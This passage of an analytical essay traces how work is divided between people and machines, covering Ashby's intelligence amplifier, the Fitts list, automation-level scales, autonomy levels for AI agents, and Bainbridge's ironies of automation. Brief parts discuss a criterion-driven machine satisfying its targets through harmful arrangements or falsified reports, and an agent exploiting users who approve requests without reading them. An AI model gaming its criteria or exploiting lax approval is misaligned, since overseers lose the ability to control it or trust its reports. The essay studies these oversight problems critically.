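ARPA's support dwindled in the mid-1970s, and SRI sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Engelbart followed it there and stayed from January 1977 to March 1984, according to the biographical note in Engelbart's *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. In 1984 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare.

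### Skill or ease

NLS also took a lot of effort to learn. Users had to memorize 31 key combinations on the five-key left-hand pad, enough for the alphabet and five other characters, and then learn the commands. In *Design Considerations*, a 1973 paper on terminals, Engelbart explained that he had designed for people who would point and give commands constantly for hours, using a command vocabulary that would become very large. For such people, a long apprenticeship is worthwhile. English drew the same lesson from the pointing tests, writing that a device's value should not be judged by its appeal to inexperienced users.

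The tests support him only in part. The beginners and the experienced users were different people, and there were only three beginners, so the results do not show that someone who starts out faster with a light pen will end up faster with a mouse. That is still a reasonable guess, and people who learn to touch-type go through something similar.

One can argue against Engelbart that most people never use any single program for hours a day. If a difficult system takes 100 hours longer to learn than an easy one and then saves six minutes in every hour of use, the learner breaks even after 1,000 hours. A full-time user gets there in about six months, but somebody who uses the system two hours a week needs about ten years, and by then it will probably have changed. An employer with high staff turnover has even less reason to pay for the training. Engelbart does not seem to have expected such a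 barrier in 1962, since the outsiders in his story become competent after fifteen hours of lessons from the computer.

The calculation assumes, though, that the two systems do the same things at different speeds. Engelbart argued that trained people would go on to do things nobody had thought of, and that people who stopped at what they could learn in the first hour would not get that far. He offered no measurement of this larger gain, and his laboratory, where it should have appeared, never ran the comparison. The adoption of his inventions suggests that outsiders would accept only a little training. The mouse, which takes a few minutes of practice, spread to desks all over the world, while hardly anyone outside the laboratory took up the five-key pad.

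## What does Ashby's intelligence amplifier amplify?

Engelbart wanted to make people better at solving problems, whereas Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems too hard for its builders. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) was thinking mostly of social and economic problems, and believed that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding". He saw little use in looking for a genius to take charge of it, since intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He supposed that when a job needed more strength than the Romans had, they sometimes thought of breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine eventually helped by letting a weak person control a strong source of power, and Ashby thought a machine could do the same for the intellect.

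### Solving a problem as selecting an answer

Ashby argued that finding the answer to a problem means selecting it from all the possible answers. He did not try to explain what intelligence really is. Producing possible answers is easy. A doodling child might happen to write the true equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. But the air and the child are just as likely to produce the false equation cos²x + sin²x = 2. A child who learns mathematics writes fewer equations because she leaves out the wrong ones.

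Ashby measured selection in bits, based on the number of options. Choosing between two options takes one bit, and every doubling of the number of options adds another. In his example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, a 1-bit selection, and asks his secretary to get the number. She has to find it among the 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000. Both have selected Green, but his small selection has led to her much larger one.

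Ashby used an analogy with physical power to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can never outdo him. A medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys might have argued in the same way that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace, because the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in both the shovelling and the burning, but the amounts involved can be very different. Similarly, a designer can make a small selection that starts a larger one, as a gardener does when he picks a sieve and lets it separate the stones from the soil.

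The stoker doesn't get any stronger, though. The extra energy comes from the coal, and the secretary's extra 14.6 bits come from whoever compiled the directory. Ashby accepted this, writing in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook he published the same year, that for the designer of a crane "there is no real amplification", only a supplement from some abundant source. He compared an amplifier to a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. He had already written in volume 16 of his journal (1952) that a "selection-supplementer" is wanted, not a selection-amplifier "in the multiplying sense".

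A machine that selects better than its designer therefore needs its own source of information. In a later paper, *What Is an Intelligent Machine?*, Ashby wrote that people and machines can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. His amplifier would get its information by trying possibilities one after another and testing the results.

### Selection by equilibrium

Telephone exchanges already used a simple device of this kind, which Ashby described in his textbook. To connect a call, a switch tried the lines in a fixed order, received a signal from each showing whether it was busy, and stopped at the first free one. The switch found a free line whatever the pattern of busy lines, although its designer knew nothing about that particular call.

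The amplifier would apply the method to larger problems. Ashby imagined two connected systems, each affecting the other. One, which he called X, contains the problem. The designer builds the other, S, so that it can come to rest only when X meets a condition he has chosen. Until then, S keeps changing things in X. The pair can therefore settle only in a state that meets the condition, and Ashby described S as having a power of veto over all other states. The designer does not have to supply the changes, because S can take them from a random source such as a noisy vacuum tube.

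Ashby had built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. It had four boxes of electrical components, each affecting the others, and four needles. The condition it had to meet was that all four needles stay steady at the centre. A bystander could set the connections however he liked. If the needles then moved away from the centre, the machine kept changing the settings inside the boxes, following a table of random numbers, until the needles came back and stayed there. There were about 300,000 combinations of settings, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed.

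Picking one combination out of 300,000 takes about 18 bits of selection, but that overstates what the homeostat did if many combinations would have worked. If one in a hundred steadied the needles, finding one took less than 7 bits. The homeostat shows that a machine can find an arrangement nobody chose for it. It is weak evidence about an economy, because each trial used almost no resources and the condition for success was easy to state and test.

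Game-playing programs are stronger evidence that a machine can outdo its designer. In his dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff explains that a chess program can be no better than its programmer if he lists all the good moves himself. But it may soon exceed him if it calculates more alternatives and keeps a better record of its successes and failures than he can. The introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's paper mentions a program that had just beaten the world backgammon champion. But games are a favourable case, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning.

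### A theorem with an "if"

Ashby restated the scheme in set theory and proved that if the combined system reaches a state it never leaves, that state meets the condition. The proof is that S makes changes whenever the condition fails, so if nothing is changing any more, the condition must hold.

This does not show that the system will ever stop changing. If no state of X meets the condition, S will keep changing forever. It will also keep changing if X can meet the condition only briefly, as an economy might reach full employment in a boom and lose it a year later. Ashby wrote that the theorem solved the problem "at least in principle", and he relied on a general tendency of systems to move toward equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby overstated this tendency. Some chaotic systems wander through practically all their possible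 states and never settle.

The gap closes if we also assume that every trial has at least a one in a thousand chance of hitting on an arrangement that meets the condition and lasts. The chance of failing every time in 10,000 trials is then at most about one in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking toward zero with more trials. But for a hard problem the chance of success on each trial may be so small that nobody could wait for the answer.

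### How long the search takes

Ashby spent the second half of his paper on this objection. He supposed a problem with 1,000 components, such as the yearly investment in heavy industry or the gap between skilled and unskilled wages, and 100 options for each. That makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or 10²⁰⁰⁰. At one test a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that did a million tests every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need at most 100 tests for each, or 100,000 in total, which would take a little over a day at one test a second.

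The difference is like that between two combination locks with 1,000 dials each. One gives no sign until every dial is right, so a thief has to try whole combinations. The other clicks whenever a single dial reaches its correct number. In the textbook's more extreme example, someone looks for one particular atom among about 10⁷³ in the visible universe. He needs about 243 questions, or four minutes at one a second, provided somebody can tell him each time which half of the remaining atoms it is in.

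Ashby expected social and economic problems to allow something like the faster search, because parts of a society are often independent of one another for a while. He cited no economic data, argued mainly from the physical world, where such independence is common, and conceded that nobody had explored the question adequately. Even a little interaction slows the search greatly. If the 1,000 components come in pairs that the machine must test together, the search takes up to 58 days. If they come in groups of five, it can take more than 60,000 years. Wages, prices and investment probably depend on one another in larger groups than that.

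Estimates of this kind can also be much too high. Ashby calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves in a chess position with ten men on each side. His figure is right only if a player moves all ten men at once. Players actually move one man per turn, so if each man can move to six squares, there are about 60 options a turn. That gives about 13 million sequences of four turns, two by each player, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

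Ashby also proposed to save time by searching a model instead of the thing itself. Le Verrier and Adams found the planet Neptune in a few months by calculation, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. For an economy, a model would have another advantage, which Ashby did not mention. In his basic design X is the real economy, so S would try random policies one after another on the people living in it. With a model, nobody has to live through the failures, but the policy it selects may not work in the real economy if the model is inaccurate.

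### An IQ of a million

Ashby wrote that a modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles provide about a tenth of one. He claimed that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to one, would give its user an IQ of a million. He evidently multiplied the average IQ, 100, by 10,000.

The multiplication makes sense for horsepower because power adds up. Two 500-horsepower engines can do the work of one with 1,000, but two people with an IQ of 100 do not amount to one with 200. An adult's IQ describes how he compares with other people of his age, and nobody could score a million because there is no population in which to rank him. An older formula for children divides mental age by actual age and multiplies by 100, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of a million would have a mental age of 100,000 years.

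Ashby's bits form a proper scale, with a zero, but they measure how much someone narrows down a set of options, so the secretary is not 15.6 times as intelligent as her employer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, another dictionary entry, treats intelligence as two abilities, drawing appropriate distinctions and choosing well among the things distinguished, and notes that Ashby dealt largely with the choosing. The man in his example has already worked out that he needs a plumber before he picks one. Licklider hoped that computers would help people with this earlier step of formulating the problem, which somebody must finish before Ashby's amplifier can start.

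### Three targets and an unwanted society

Ashby's example of a formulated problem was for the machine to find a stable organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family.

A government could meet all three targets in ways that hardly anyone would want. It could draft everyone without a job into labour camps, forbid people to leave home after work, and pay each family £600 a year in money that was rapidly losing value. Expelling half the population would also help, since the limits on unemployment and crime are absolute numbers. The police could also stop recording assaults, because S receives information about the society only through the channel that connects them, and a false report would bring S to rest just as a real improvement would.

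S would not be biased toward such arrangements. It would stop at the first arrangement of any kind that passed the test and lasted. If a hundred unwelcome arrangements pass for every welcome one, and the search is equally likely to reach any of them, it will end in an unwelcome one about 99 times in 100.

Ashby noted that how much people select depends on what other conditions they might have named, but he did not discuss the harm that leaving some out could do. People could add limits on prices or guarantee freedom of movement, but they would have to think of each condition in advance. Licklider had similarly complained that programmers had to foresee every alternative before a run began. It would be safer if someone looked at each proposed arrangement and added a condition whenever he saw something wrong, but Ashby's design includes no such person. This is easy to miss in the telephone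 example, where the man's choice of Green settles everything that matters. The three targets, however, leave most features of the society for the machine to decide.

Ashby wrote that once the designer has built S and connected it to X, the process runs automatically as far as the designer is concerned. Krippendorff says the intelligence that the machine amplifies enters through the choice of criterion and the machine's construction. S would also start again on its own whenever society slipped outside the limits. This makes it an autonomous machine, like the computer that runs the ambulance service alone. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a magazine report on the paper, compared the amplifier to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the muscle power of the man who controls it. But a bulldozer driver steers every push. Ashby's textbook describes a crane whose operator raises a lever one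 inch with a force of one pound to lift a 1,000-pound load one inch, but his intelligence amplifier has no comparable lever.

### What Engelbart did with the phrase

Engelbart credited the term to Ashby in a passage called "Intelligence Amplification", in Section II of his 1962 report. During the study, people had joked that he was looking for an intelligence amplifier. He rejected the term at first because he wanted to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent.

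Engelbart changed his mind after asking where the intelligence of a computer system is. One can follow a complicated program down from its statements to machine instructions, then to circuits and transistors, without finding any part that has the intelligence. He concluded that the intelligence came from how the parts were organised, and he called this synergism, meaning that parts achieve more together than separately. He thought human intelligence arose from nerve cells in the same way, and that tools, language and methods added further layers. In that sense, he wrote, "artificial intelligence" had been developing for centuries.

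In Ashby's account the machine has the amplified intelligence, because it selects more than its designer did. Engelbart attributed it to the H-LAM/T system, a trained person together with the means he uses, and regarded those means as the amplifier. Ashby's homeostat would keep correcting its needles after he went home, but Engelbart's architect has to be at the screen for work on the building to continue. The architect also knows why the building looks as it does, because he made the decisions, whereas someone given an economic policy by Ashby's machine would know only that it had passed the test.

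## How should work be divided between people and machines?

Most real systems fall somewhere between Ashby's machine and Engelbart's architect, so someone has to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Engineers call this function allocation, and research on it began with air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body planning future equipment, paid ten psychologists to identify what research it needed on the people who would operate that equipment.

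*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts et al., 1951) described four roles people might have. The system could run by itself, or people could monitor it. People could also keep a few critical functions such as planning, or stay in control with better displays and computing aids. These roles roughly match the four ambulance control rooms, in reverse order. To help planners choose, the psychologists listed what people and the machines of the day each seemed to do better.

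| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
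| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one test, experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see the instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first movement, and an automatic pilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists described other entries as little better than informed opinion. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

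### The six human advantages in 2026

Anyone who uses the Fitts list literally will give each function to whichever side the list says does it better, so its entries need to be true. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) put the eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries. The answers favoured machines on detection, perception and long-term memory, which the list counts as human advantages.

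The evidence about perception and memory is firmer than that poll of opinions. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites research in which computers did better than people, under certain conditions, at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general knowledge questions. Fitts and his colleagues illustrated human perception with a driver who recognises his own car from any angle, however dusty it is. Image-recognition software can now do this too.

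Inductive reasoning is a better test, because the psychologists wrote flatly in 1951 that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could do it, meaning one that could form new principles from masses of observations. Machine learning now does this in a simple sense. Given thousands of past ambulance journeys, a program can work out how rain and the time of day affect driving times, although no programmer wrote the rule. De Winter and Dodou accept this as induction. The psychologists' own example was Einstein's theory, which is a much higher standard. Researchers have made a discovery with an AI system, but that doesn't show that a machine can meet this standard alone. The 1951 statement is now false as written, and only a narrower claim about the hardest kind of induction is still arguable.

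The psychologists thought people were better at improvising because a machine would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Ashby's homeostat had already cast doubt on that assumption by finding settings that nobody had chosen for it, and language models now write computer programs and plans that no designer foresaw. The psychologists described judgment as drawing on similar past cases to handle an emergency unlike any of them. The human advantage in judgment is also in doubt, since de Winter and Dodou cite work in which statistical prediction competes with it.

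None of the six therefore holds as a general rule in 2026, though people may still do better in particular cases. The ambulance dispatcher, for example, might have had no advantage if the computer had also known about the closed bridge. Fitts and his colleagues also stated a principle that has held up better than their list. They wrote that, other things being equal, whoever is best informed should make the decision, and that it should be made near the source of the information.

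### The paradox of comparability

Fitts himself saw a problem with even a perfectly accurate list. De Winter and Dodou quote a 1962 paper in which he argued that if psychologists understood how a man performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could then presumably build a device that performed it as well or better. If engineers couldn't, this only showed how little psychologists knew. Jordan, a critic of the list, concluded in 1963 that to the extent that a man becomes comparable to a machine, "we do not really need him any more".

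To compare the dispatcher with a computer at choosing crews, an engineer has to write down the information the choice depends on, the options, and what makes a choice good. These make up most of the specification for a program that chooses crews. Whatever he cannot write down stays with the dispatcher for that reason, not because he found her better at it than a machine. On this argument, the human column of the list holds only the tasks that engineers have not yet specified, and it shrinks as they learn to specify more.

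De Winter and Dodou reply that the psychologists had credited people with abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as induction. This answer was good in 1951 but is weak now, since by De Winter and Dodou's own account computers now perform induction.

A better reply is that people can compare results without knowing how anyone gets them. An ambulance service can count how often a dispatcher sends the quickest crew without understanding how she decides. For decades engineers could not automate such decisions because they could not describe how people made them, and this protected people's jobs. Machine learning has removed much of that protection. A computer trained on thousands of the dispatcher's decisions and their outcomes may match her even if nobody can explain how either of them decides. It needs only enough examples and a way to score them, so Jordan's conclusion applies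 to more tasks now than it did in 1963.

Jordan called the facts in every version of the list correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. He and other critics thought designers should ask how each could supply what the other lacks.

### When neither side is always better

The list also assigns whole functions to either people or machines, though the better performer may change from one case to the next. Suppose the computer sends the best crew on 97 percent of ordinary calls and the dispatcher does so on 94 percent. When something has happened that the computer has no data about, such as the closed bridge, it is right on 40 percent of calls and she is right on 85 percent. With these invented figures, the computer does better overall if fewer than one call in 16 involves something it has no data about.

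If exactly one call in 16 is unusual, the computer and the dispatcher would each choose correctly about 93 percent of the time. Giving her the unusual calls and the computer all the others would raise this to about 96 percent. Engineers call this dynamic allocation, because the division changes while the work goes on. But the calls are hard to sort. The computer cannot pick out the ones affected by a flood it doesn't know about, and if the dispatcher has to check every call, the arrangement saves her little work. One way to avoid sorting them is to let both take part in every decision.

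### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Engineers mostly know the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). In the ambulance control room, that version would look like this.

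| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the dispatcher does everything |
| 2 | Lists every crew she could send |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few crews |
| 4 | Suggests one crew |
| 5 | Suggests one crew and sends it if she approves |
| 6 | Sends the crew unless she cancels the order within, say, ten seconds |
| 7 | Sends the crew and then tells her |
| 8 | Sends the crew and tells her only if she asks |
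| 9 | Sends the crew and tells her only if it judges that she should know |
| 10 | Chooses and sends the crew, and ignores her |

The largest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If the dispatcher is busy on the telephone, no ambulance leaves at level 5, but at level 6 one leaves without her approval. The risk is delay at level 5 and sending the wrong crew at level 6. Augmentation therefore gives way to automation at about this point. Levels 7 to 10 mostly reduce what she finds out, since the computer has already taken over the choice.

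The scale describes how a decision is made but not how the information for it is gathered, so the control room where the computer only shows a map is hard to place on it. The computer recommends nothing, which suggests level 1 or 2, but it may do a lot of work to track every ambulance.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. In the control room, these would be the stages.

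- **Acquiring information:** locating the caller and the ambulances, and finding out which roads are open.
- **Analysing it:** estimating how long each crew would take.
- **Deciding:** choosing a crew.
- **Acting:** sending the order and directing the crew to the patient.

Two control rooms can then have the same level of automation for the decision and still leave the dispatcher with very different amounts of work. In one, satellite positioning locates the ambulances, software estimates the driving times, and the computer suggests a crew. In the other, the computer suggests a crew based on positions the dispatcher types in as the crews report them. Both are at level 4 for the decision, but the second dispatcher spends much of a busy night typing.

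The stages also help to locate a fault. The computer sent a crew toward the closed bridge because the first stage failed. Its estimate of the driving time and its choice of crew would have been sensible if the road had been open. A planner who knows this might connect the computer to road sensors and leave the decision at level 5, or automate the decision further once the sensors had proved reliable.

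Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation mainly by their effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes came second. This is harder than using the Fitts list, because the designer needs to predict how people will behave in a system that does not exist yet. The work is also less orderly than the four stages. A dispatcher may hear a caller gasp, change her mind about the crew and ask another question, all within a few seconds.

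### The substitution myth

The four stages still divide the work between people and machines, an approach that some researchers rejected altogether. According to De Winter and Dodou, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that function allocation depends on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else as it was. They denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker later argued that using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than cancelling a human weakness. Dekker and Woods advised designers to ask how a machine can become a good "team player" instead of asking who does what.

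The dispatcher knew about the closed bridge because she talked to her crews all day. Suppose the service now lets the computer send the orders and keeps her on to catch its mistakes, since she is better at noticing unusual events. Her ability to notice them depended on sending the orders herself. Once the crews receive their orders on a screen, they have less reason to talk to her, and she may not hear about the next bridge closure.

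Automation also changes the work left to people. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. Parasuraman and colleagues agreed with the critics that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", but they thought designers could predict the changes well enough to choose a level of automation. Dekker and Woods wanted to abandon the question of which level to choose.

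De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory rather than a design method, and assess it by six criteria for such theories, including simplicity, fit with observed data and generality. The theory is that designers automate a function if machines do it better and otherwise leave it to people. They argue that this fits aviation, robotics and driving, and that more elaborate rival theories are less general. For example, one model for timing the messages a car shows its driver requires intricate calculations from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and they doubt that it works outside the laboratory. They also object that the idea of teamwork between people and machines does not tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and that it is hard to prove wrong.

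They have a point against Dekker and Woods, because even good team players need to know who is doing what. The 1951 report also anticipated some of the changes the critics describe, and warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his manual skill.

But the theory behind Fitts's list has lasted partly because it is so modest. It predicts only that designers will give work to whichever side does it better, so applying it requires already knowing which side that is. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou supported it by noting that human operators usually kept the diagnosis, planning and decisions. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions themselves, now draft and revise their own plans. The theory still holds only if someone moves planning to the machines' column, and the list offers no way to tell in advance when to do so. It describes past automation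 reasonably well but is a poor guide to what machines will take over next. Fitts himself was harsher, and in 1962 called his effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

AI agents have raised the same question again, and researchers have again proposed scales with numbered levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

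1. **Operator.** The user plans the work, reads the sources and analyses the data, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a document when he asks.
2. **Collaborator.** They agree on a plan and split it. The user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis, and he can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice, for example about which topics to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
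4. **Approver.** The agent does the work and contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read a log of what it has done, and his only control is an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues keep Sheridan and Verplank's idea of a scale on which the person does less at each step, but they apply it to a long task with hundreds of decisions, which changes what approval means. At level 5 of the older scale, a dispatcher approves every order. Feng's approver is asked only about actions that he listed beforehand or that the agent considers important, so the agent makes most decisions alone and partly controls which ones reach him. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise an important action. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading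 them, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this.

They drop the four stages and give the whole task one level. Yet in their own collaborator example, the agent does the reading and the user does the analysis, so the level differs by stage. A single number would not show this division, or the difference between an agent that gathers data unsupervised and one that publishes the results unsupervised, which is more dangerous.

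Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, so the division of work need not depend on who is better at it. A very capable agent can stay at a low level of autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before each action. This departs from Licklider, whose partnership was useful only while people did some things better than machines. On the newer view, people can keep a role because someone decided they should, for instance so that they learn the skill or remain accountable for the result.

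Their proposed test of autonomy does not separate the two, though. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help and rates it at level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. An agent that often fails would therefore miss level 5 even if it never consulted anyone and nobody supervised it. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is closer to Fitts's question than to the one Feng and colleagues set out to answer.

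The levels could matter in practice because Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular set of tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it after changing either. Feng and colleagues point out that the level would not capture all the risk, since an agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

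The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses a different scale, with levels from 0 to 5. At its level 3, the agent decides when to hand control back to a person, which works only if the person is ready to take it.

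Users do not always know their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which participants were unsure what their agents could do and what their own part was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give any instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

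## What happens to people who supervise automation?

Some users of AI agents do not know when they should take over. Plant operators and pilots had this problem long before, and Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make it worse. She wrote mainly about process industries, where an operator keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect.

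### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers may want to remove the operator because they consider him unreliable and inefficient. Bainbridge answered that designers make mistakes too, and that these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator every task they cannot think how to automate, as critics of the Fitts list had noticed. Bainbridge added that these tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and that designers may give little thought to helping the operator do them.

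One of those jobs is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for some years may control the plant like a beginner. He also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Taking over after a failure also calls for more skill than usual.

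An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. In her day, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in immediately has very little information to act on.

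The operator's other main job is to watch. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people pay little attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

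Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. Engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask him to check that it works well. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, although the engineers brought in the computer because they did not trust human judgment for the job. She called this monitoring "an impossible task".

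Supervising automation is also the kind of idle but responsible job that the National Research Council described the same year. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how easily a plant can be shut down and how quickly its faults develop. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. A fault that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. When faults develop somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

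To help operators monitor the system, she recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and automation that fails obviously. A control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so it should also report unusual activity. If the operator has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the operator can follow, even if another method is more efficient.

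She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skills. If managers found that laughable, they would have to pay for simulator practice instead. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies.

Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. If five crews run a plant that needs manual control once a month, each crew takes over two or three times a year. If engineers then prevent nine out of ten of these failures, each crew will take over about once in four years. The plant is much more reliable, but its crews get far less practice at handling the failures that remain.

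Bainbridge also expected difficulties with computers that advise an operator who stays in control, which is closer to what Licklider wanted. In one study, a system did worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his work. She wondered, too, whether an operator would learn much from a display so clear that he never had to think about it.

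### Relying too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures. People "misuse" automation when they rely on it too much, and so fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. They "disuse" it when they neglect it or use it too little. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for the people who remain.

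False alarms are a common reason operators under-use automation, and they often occur because designers overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults and sounds by mistake in 1 percent of the other hours. Over 10,000 hours it will sound about 100 times by mistake and about once for a real fault. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 99 times out of 100. Designers could make the alarm less sensitive, but then it would miss more faults.

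Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both failures. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on automation in June 1995, on the way from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's satellite navigation antenna came loose within about an hour of departure. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its heading and speed, without accounting for wind or current, and showed the change only by a brief alarm and a few small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate.

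The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took each position from the same receiver and did not compare it with a separate radio navigation system on board. After more than a day the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was. The hourly plots were as ineffective as the logs Bainbridge described, and the receiver's failure was not obvious. The accident is evidence of over-reliance but little evidence of lost skill, since checking the other system would have exposed the error.

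### Endoscopists after three months with AI

To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

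Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. Doctors who hurry find fewer growths, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Even with the software on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients,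 a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. If the software helps, this may mean the patients or the pace had changed, although it could also mean the doctors had become less careful. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

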